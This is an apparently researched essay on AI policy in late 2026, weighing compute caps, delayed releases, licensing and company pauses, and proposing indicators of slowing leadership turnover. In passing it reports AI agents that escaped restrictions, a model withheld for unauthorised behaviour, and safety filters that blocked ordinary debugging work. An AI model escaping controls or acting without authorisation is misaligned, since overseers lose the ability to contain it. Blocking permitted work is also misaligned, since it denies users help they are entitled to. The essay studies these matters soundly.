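On 28 September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model its own researchers had raised safety concerns about. The next day Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these measures slows development by itself. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January.

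The mandatory measures came from the US government and concerned national security. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. On 19 November a new rule began to require licences for some foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

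These steps are of four kinds, which affect turnover differently:

| Measure | Challengers | Attempts | Adoption of new designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute or automated research | More, if only the leaders face limits and followers come within reach | Fewer large training runs | Easier for designs that save compute, harder for designs that need large tests |
| Delayed release | Unchanged | Unchanged inside companies, later in public | Little direct effect |
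| Approval or licensing | Fewer, if approval is expensive | Fewer | Harder for unfamiliar designs, unless regulators also withdraw old ones |
| Halt by one company | One fewer for a time | Slightly fewer | Easier inside that company, if it uses the time to redesign |

### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk examined how a slowdown in only the United States would affect Chinese developers. In its first scenario, American companies face limits on what they can use, such as caps on compute or on the use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that these companies would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because a company that gives up half its chips loses one doubling of compute rather than half its lead.

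The formula derived earlier from the Institute for Progress's estimate (3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the compute ratio, with copying worth 6.5 months to the follower) shows how far this reasoning goes:

| Compute that American companies keep | Advantage over Chinese ones | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 10 months | 3 months |
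| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None |

The conclusion holds for moderate limits but not for severe ones. If the November rule also halved Chinese developers' compute, American companies could give up half of theirs and keep their present lead. Limits that bind only the leaders could also increase turnover by bringing followers close enough to overtake them.

The November rule is a test of how less compute affects a developer. Moonshot rents most of its chips abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing them all could stretch the usual six months between its major releases to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot would then make half as many major releases or fewer. Z.AI has fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because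 American companies have made distillation harder.

Shortage may also encourage new designs. In November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). The rule was only days old, so neither development may have been a response to it.

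In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects obstacles to distillation to delay minor releases, which depend on post-training. He expects limits on rented chips to delay flagship models, which need a large main training run. Companies that do fewer main runs also have fewer chances to change the basic network.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. That would allow at most four to six generations a year, close to the present pace, so it would change little now. But if automated research could produce a new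 generation every few weeks, the wait would hold the pace near today's. It would also give evaluators two or three months to find a harmful trait before the model could pass it on to its successor.

### Delayed release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building but test each model for longer before they release it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese developer matches it in October, nine months after it was finished and seven months after its release. If the company instead held the model for six more months, until September, a follower that depends entirely on copying would match it the following April, 15 months after it was finished, while a follower that copies nothing would still match it in October.

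The delay therefore can't narrow the true gap and may widen it. It can narrow the public gap from seven months to as little as one, which would cost the American company sales. ChinaTalk expects the delay to roughly preserve the American lead and doubts that the lost revenue would all go to Chinese developers. The argument is sound as long as the company can still pay for its research while the model earns nothing.

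A delay of this kind improves safety less than it seems to. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would use a possibly flawed model on its own work for longer. If the rule also applies to repairs, a two-month hold would lengthen a five-month correction cycle to seven months, allowing 3.4 corrections in 24 months instead of 4.8. Regulators could avoid this by letting fixes through faster than new abilities.

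GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a withheld release. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Fifty days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's alignment tests compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld model, so they don't show how much OpenAI fixed in those seven weeks. But OpenAI replaced a model it considered unsafe without ever selling it, and tied with Anthropic for first place when it released the replacement.

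### Approval and licensing

Amodei also wants a government to be able to block models that fail independent tests. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the White House introduced what amounts to licensing, according to a description relayed in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

An approval process can preserve an existing design if it clears variations on approved systems faster than new designs. Suppose an unfamiliar network takes three months to approve and a variation on the transformer takes two weeks. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, rivals gain about three points in the extra two and a half months. The unfamiliar network would have to start about three points ahead to match them on release, but the average change of leader since GPT-4 has raised the top score by only 2.1 points.

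Aviation regulators let a manufacturer certify a new version of an approved aircraft with less work than a new aircraft needs, and pilots can switch to it with little retraining. These rules encouraged Boeing to keep the airframe of the 737, which first flew in 1967. In 2011, hurried by competition from a new Airbus model, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a replacement. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software to compensate, and faults in that software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. American regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, during which Boeing rewrote the software but kept the airframe.

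The history of medicines is more encouraging. In 1962 the US Congress began to require proof that a drug works, not only that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year had since fallen by more than half. His critics replied that the decline had started before the law and that other countries had seen one too. But the law also covered drugs introduced since 1938, and by 1984 regulators had reviewed about 3,400 of those products and found roughly 1,050 ineffective. Companies had kept selling them because patients and doctors often couldn't tell that they didn't work.

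In AI models too, competition is least likely to remove that sort of flaw. So regulation can slow the arrival of new designs and still speed up the removal of bad ones, if it covers products already on sale. A law that required testing only for new models would only slow the new ones.

Nuclear regulation has done little to bring in new designs. American rules were developed around light water reactors, and in December 2023 the regulator approved construction of a reactor with a different coolant for the first time in over 50 years. But few companies applied during that time, so the rules were at most part of the reason for the gap.

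Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with industries such as nuclear power, where the risks are understood well enough to assess in detail. Reaching that understanding for AI could take decades, so he suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices when they release early products and revise them often. Critics would then do better to ask how often a company revises its practices than how rigorously it justifies them. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, wants governments to encourage this approach instead of fixing detailed requirements too soon. Requiring today's safety methods could keep them in use longer than is justified, whereas requiring a result leaves companies free to replace them.

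Rules may also have little effect. Zvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major companies already test their models before release, and he sees no obvious way to stop a determined company from meeting a reporting requirement only on paper. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

### A halt by one company

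A pause by one company barely affects the industry's turnover. In the illustration, where three companies each make five attempts a year with a 50% chance of success, a six-week pause by one of them lowers the total from 7.5 replacements a year to about 7.2.

The halt can matter more inside the company. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved over 100 staff to safety work when it postponed its training run. The company paused just before a main run, when changes are easiest to make. It has said only that it will improve security and alignment, so outsiders don't know whether either will change. Six weeks is also less time than OpenAI took in the summer to repair the restrictions around its agents, and that repair needed no new main run. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January,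 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

At 14 points a year, a six-week pause would set Anthropic back about 1.6 points, which is less than an average change of leader, but a year-long pause would set it back 14. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that executives see a need for a slowdown, but for this reason none of them can begin one alone. Slowing down together might be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat an agreement to do so as competitors restricting output, which antitrust law forbids, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Companies that want a long slowdown therefore need the government's help, even if they oppose regulation.

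### Whether rules protect the companies that ask for them

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that evaluators, audits and licences would burden newcomers far more than established companies and might restrict open-weight models, which are a long-term threat to Anthropic's business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down.

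Companies have shaped rules in their own favour before. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes how Washington State, with Microsoft's support, passed a facial recognition law that made audits optional when many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology. The law's weakness protected the product, and a weak AI law could similarly protect a flawed training method by giving it official approval.

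How much rules exclude newcomers depends on their cost and on whom they cover. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists typical American proposals, such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, and describes them as cheap. These proposals apply only to the biggest companies. If testing cost $10 million, it would add 1% to 2% to the cost of a training run like GPT-6 Astra's but double the budget of a developer that spends $10 million on a model. A threshold based on size would exempt the smaller developer. Only three companies have ever led Epoch's index, and there was no licensing law for most of that time, so regulation can't be the main reason newcomers fail to reach the front.

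Unrestricted competition also preserves designs, which is the best reply to the charge of entrenchment. A six-month redesign that sets a company back seven points at the present pace would set it back 3.5 if everyone slowed to half speed, and not at all if everyone stopped. A common slowdown thus lets companies make changes that would otherwise set them back too far, including safety changes that don't raise a model's score. But it does not require them to make these changes, and a company could instead spend the time preparing a larger version of the same design.

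### Limits that depend on better safety methods

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a level of pretraining progress and not go beyond it until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to today's monitors that read a model's reasoning. Under this proposal, the end of a slowdown would depend on a change of method.

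He would measure progress mainly by the log-perplexity of base models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.91 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely ones. OpenAI published these values, measured on its own internal code:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
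| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that safety work is unlikely to keep up. His limit would stop companies from using such advances to build models beyond the agreed level, though they could still use them to reach that level more cheaply. A cap on compute instead gives companies more reason to seek these advances, because a more efficient network lets them build more capable models with the same chips.

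He concedes that companies use different test data, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. The difference in test data may be manageable. Microsoft scored its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

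A more serious problem, which he also concedes, is that perplexity leaves out post-training. Zvi observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. Epoch's index rose by about 27 points between those two models, mostly because of reasoning. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, the lead could still have changed hands many times, and the models would have become far more capable without any improvement in monitoring. Pachocki wants to use other measurements alongside perplexity but has not yet said which.

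## Signs that turnover is slowing

If companies agreed to slow down, they would probably say so. But turnover could also slow because one company gained a large lead, or because new designs became too expensive to try. In those cases, outsiders would have to infer the change from indirect measurements.

| Indicator | What it measures | Latest reading | What would suggest slowing | What could mislead |
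|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reign, by model | How long a model keeps the record on Epoch's index | Median about seven weeks | A reign of more than 19 weeks, or 40 on the most cautious assumption | Tiny leads that count as changes; deliberate pauses |
| Length of reign, by company | How long a company keeps the record, whichever of its models is ahead | Median about 11 weeks | About 74 weeks | The best model may be private |
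| Companies near the frontier | How many have a model within six months of the best one | Six in August 2026 | Two or fewer for a year | The count drops whenever the record jumps |
| Follower's time lag | Months since the leader was where the follower is now | About four for the best open-weight models | More than a year, and growing | Followers may tune models to benchmarks |
| Leader's share of compute | The leader's chips compared with the next company's | No reliable count | Well over three times the next company's | Companies divide their chips differently |
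| Gap between internal and public models | Time from a company's first use of a model to its release | Perhaps two months | More than six months of heavy internal use | Safety testing also delays releases |
| Automation of AI research | How much research AI does without help | OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours | Agents that reliably finish 40-hour projects | Companies choose the tasks and report the results |
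| Variety of designs | Whether leading models differ in their basic method | All appear to be transformers trained to reason | No leading company testing an alternative at scale | Companies keep their experiments secret |
| Time from flaw to replacement | The length of the correction cycle | 48 to 82 days for OpenAI's escaped agents | More than four months at today's pace of progress | Only flaws that someone noticed count |

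Most of these thresholds are rough judgements. The two for reigns come from a calculation.

### How long a reign must last to be surprising

Suppose that the leading model has the same chance of losing first place every day. If the mean reign is m, the chance that a reign lasts longer than t is

e^(−t/m)

One 21-week reign would be weak evidence that turnover had slowed. With a mean of seven weeks, a reign has a 5% chance of lasting more than 21 weeks. But 16 reigns began and ended between February 2024 and June 2026, and the chance that at least one of 16 lasts that long is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. To keep the chance of a false alarm across all 16 at 5%, we would have to wait for a reign of about 40 weeks.

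GPT-4 led for 50 weeks, so it would have passed this threshold in December 2023. Ten weeks later Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and rapid turnover began. A lead that long is good evidence that something is different from the comparison period, but it doesn't show that the leader will stay ahead.

The 40-week threshold is also very slow to detect a real change. If the mean reign doubled to 14 weeks, the average wait for a reign of 40 weeks would be

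14 × (e^(40/14) − 1) = 230 weeks

which is more than four years.

### Whether past reigns fit a constant chance

The lengths of reigns don't fit a constant chance of replacement well. Using the release dates in Epoch AI's September table and adding GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, we get 18 completed reigns since GPT-4, with a mean of 55 days. If the chance of replacement were constant, the standard deviation would be about as large as the mean, but it is only 25 days.

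| Length of reign | Expected with a constant chance | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 weeks | 4.1 | 0 |
| 2 to 15 weeks | 11.3 | 18 |
| Over 15 weeks | 2.6 | 0 |

The lack of very short reigns is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on leaving out Claude Fable 5.1's possible two days in the lead and Claude Fable 5.2's eight days alone at the top. Including them lowers the mean reign to 50 days and raises the standard deviation to 28, but reign lengths are still much more regular than they would be if the chance of losing the lead were constant.

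Much of this regularity comes from OpenAI's release schedule. Since April 2025, OpenAI has replaced its own record-holder six times, and five of those replacements came seven to nine weeks after the previous one. Reigns ended by a rival lasted anywhere from 16 to 104 days. So the seven-week median partly measures how often OpenAI releases a model. If OpenAI released its best models once a year, reigns would get longer even if its rivals were as close as before.

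Regular reigns make a long one more surprising. A simple model with about the right spread treats each replacement as five steps that must happen in turn, each with a constant chance of finishing on any given day. With a mean reign of seven weeks, the two assumptions give very different results:

| | Constant chance | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given reign passes 21 weeks | 5% | 0.1% |
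| Chance that at least one of 16 does | 56% | 1.4% |
| Length with a 5% chance of occurring among 16 reigns | 40 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Average wait to notice that reigns have doubled in length | 4.4 years | 14 months |

A 19-week reign would therefore justify a closer look, though companies could change their schedules for many reasons. A 40-week reign would be hard to attribute to chance under either assumption.

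Reigns by company are less regular. The ten completed since GPT-4 lasted 98 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74, so we can't rule out that the leader has a constant chance of losing its place. If it does, about one reign in ten would last as long as OpenAI's 216 days in 2025, so that reign was unremarkable. To keep the chance of a false alarm across ten reigns to 5%, we would treat a reign as a sign of slowing only if it lasted about 74 weeks.

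### Choosing the yardstick in advance

Epoch AI counts any increase in the record as a change of leader. It accepts that some reigns would lengthen "moderately" if it counted only statistically significant changes. But if a new leader had to beat the last one counted by at least two points, the 17 changes up to June 2026 would become nine, and the median reign would double to 14 weeks. Switching from the first rule to the second halfway through the period would therefore make turnover appear to slow when it hadn't.

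The choice of test matters as much. In late November 2026, three companies were each in first place somewhere:

- Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, as PYMNTS reported.
- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site, Fable 5.2 came seventh there, with the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier.
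- GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, add that it was bad at software engineering.

The gaps between leading models can be very small. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in October by a single point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A slowdown in turnover on one ranking is therefore weak evidence until it appears on another.

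Release counts are a poor substitute for any of these. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 large models in the six weeks to 18 November and 44 in 2026 up to that date, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Only six models took the record on Epoch's index in that time. Many of the others were cheaper models that nobody expected to lead. A company could release more and more of these while no rival challenged its lead.

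A model's time in first place can overstate how long it was the best one available. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for part of its 86 days at the top because of US export controls. For some of those days, the best model most customers could use was another company's or an older one of Anthropic's.

### Counting the companies that could take the lead

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, six months of progress is worth seven points. On Epoch AI's September table, the number of companies within seven points of the record was:

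| Date | Companies | Which |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 5 | OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic |
| End of May 2026 | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Mid-August 2026 | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI |

GPT-5.5 Pro had just raised the record, which made the field look emptier in the first two rows than it was. Google missed the May count by a tenth of a point, and in August DeepSeek and Meta each missed by about a third of a point. Fable 5.2's large jump in November probably cut the count again. A low count should therefore last for a year before we give it much weight.

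Six months is also a generous limit for studying leadership turnover, since a company that far behind the leader will rarely take first place. In August, only OpenAI was within three months of Anthropic. The larger group of companies within six months matters more for how many designs companies try.

### Early signs

Some causes of a slowdown should be visible before its effects. Companies sign contracts for chips months or years before they train models on them, so a shift in compute toward one company could give early warning. The advantage a leader needs to stay ahead is probably between the threefold one that didn't keep OpenAI ahead of Anthropic this year and the 16-fold one that American companies have over Chinese ones. The warning would be stronger if the leader was also using more of its chips for research.

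The gap between internal and public models could be a more direct warning sign. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are good at coding or research for their own use. Seven thought a government might step in to prevent secrecy.

A long gap before a release doesn't always mean that a company is pulling ahead. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. The effect of a delay on a company's lead depends on whether the company uses the model to build the next one in the meantime.

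One researcher in the interviews expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Rankings of public models would then not show the slowdown. OpenAI and Google could keep replacing each other at the top of Epoch's index every few weeks while Anthropic, for example, used a much better model that nobody outside the company had tested.

The degree of automation is the other early sign. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected a progression like this one:

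1. AI speeds up researchers' work, but people still have to check it.
2. AI handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction.
3. AI carries out whole research projects, from the idea to the result.

OpenAI's agents seem to be in the second stage. Some of the researchers expected systems that could complete projects of 40 hours or more. If only one company had agents that could do that reliably, we should expect its advantage over its rivals to grow before it appeared in any ranking.

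These signs appear early because they concern the causes of slower turnover, which also means they can be wrong. A company might gather more compute and waste it, or automate its research and find that experiments still limit its progress.

### Signs that may come too late

The length of a reign is a late sign because we have to wait for the reign to happen. At today's pace, 19 weeks of waiting costs little. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same wait would cover several years' worth of progress:

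| Sign | Time needed to see it | Progress in that time, at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Model reign of 19 weeks | 4 months | 3.7 years' worth |
| Model reign of 40 weeks | 9 months | 7.7 years' worth |
| Company reign of 74 weeks | 17 months | 14 years' worth |

By then the leader might already have secured its position. Shorter thresholds would help if companies also released models more often, but we would need new data to set them, which would also take time to collect.

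A halt in design turnover is even harder to detect from the record. At roughly 0.3 large changes of method a year, the chance of seeing none for three years is 41% even if turnover hasn't slowed, and it falls to 5% only after ten years. This makes a lack of new designs useless as a warning, so we have to look at whether companies are still testing alternatives.

The follower's time lag should grow before reigns get longer. But it is backward-looking and depends on public releases, so the gap in points would show a sudden speed-up by the leader sooner.

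Some signs would appear only after choices could no longer be changed. If progress is fast, one company leading for 74 weeks could be such a sign. Another is a known flaw that stays in every leading model because nobody can replace the method that causes it. We can measure how long a flaw took to correct only after someone has found it and replaced the system, so the data omit the worst cases, in which nobody notices the flaw or nobody can act on it. Measured correction times could even get shorter while companies fix easy flaws quickly and miss the serious ones.

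### What companies don't publish

The early signs are the ones with the worst data. Outsiders would need to know:

- **How much compute each company has, and how it divides it.** In a mid-2026 edition of its table, Epoch AI gives no estimate of training compute for any of the seven models that took the record after GPT-5, and it marks the GPT-5 estimate "speculative". It has better estimates for several Chinese models with open weights, which are further from the frontier.
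- **When a company first used each model internally, and how good the model was.** The same table includes an unreleased Google system for mathematicians and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but neither has a score on the index.
- **Whether a new model comes from a new main training run.** Companies usually don't say, so we can't tell a new network from an old one with more post-training. They also rarely say which earlier models wrote its training data or graded its answers.
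- **How much research goes to designs other than the transformer.** This would be the best single indicator of design turnover, and it is probably among the facts companies are least willing to share.
- **When people found each serious flaw, and how the company fixed it.** OpenAI published dates for the Hugging Face incident, but only because the victim had already made it public.
- **How much of the research AI does, measured the same way everywhere.** OpenAI and Anthropic each report figures of their own, and nobody can compare them.

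Some of this information would reveal trade secrets, but dates would reveal much less. For each model, a company could publish when the main training run began and ended, when staff first used the model for research, and when customers got it. These dates would be enough to measure the internal gap and to separate new networks from updates. Outside evaluators could see details of compute and experiments in confidence and publish only broad ranges. They would need the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised but, according to Zvi, had not yet given.

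### Signs that turnover is holding up

Evidence against a slowdown deserves the same attention and should also meet a standard we set beforehand. The clearest sign that turnover in leadership isn't slowing would be a fourth company taking the record on more than one index. In August, Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 157.3 points against 157.1 for Google's best model at the time, which suggests a company outside the usual three can at least match one of them. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth on Arena in November but was nine points behind Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

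Newer companies can also still get fairly close. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, had a model on Epoch's table by July 2026 that was 12 points behind the record, or about ten months at the recent pace. Getting this close shows that a company can raise the money and train a competent model. A new company would have to take first place to show that it can overtake the leaders.

For design, we would want to see a leading developer put a different basic method into its best model. The spread of reasoning training is the standard for comparison. Two recent models do depart from the usual design:

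- Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini is a "looped" transformer, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in November, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), against 65 for Fable 5.2.
- Google's experimental DiffusionGemma gives up writing one token at a time and produces text by diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* gives its size as 26 billion parameters, which is small for a model from a leading company.

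Neither model is close to the frontier, and the looped model is still a transformer. But companies would try a new design on small models first. If Google used diffusion in a flagship Gemini model and its rivals then copied it, that would be good evidence that the designs of leading models can still change. A small experimental release each year, with no effect on the flagship models, would be much weaker evidence.

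The sign that matters most for safety is a company replacing a method after it fails. Repairs around a model are common, and some have made the product worse. When Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic had added stricter filters that reportedly passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5's overall score on one benchmark was about ten points lower than in June, and that the filters could also catch ordinary debugging work. Anthropic accepted a worse product for a stronger safeguard. But the suspension was tied to government controls, so we can't conclude that competition alone would have produced the same change. The filters also restricted what the model could do without changing how Anthropic trained it.

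Stronger evidence would come from a company that traced a flaw to its training, dropped the method responsible, and accepted some loss of capability without a government order. The company would also need to show that the flaw was gone, using tests it hadn't trained the new model on. No leading company seems to have publicly done all of this for a frontier model. The next obvious chance is Anthropic's postponed training run, due to begin in January 2027. If Anthropic says afterwards which parts of its training it changed and why, outsiders can judge whether it replaced a method during the delay or only improved the security around it.
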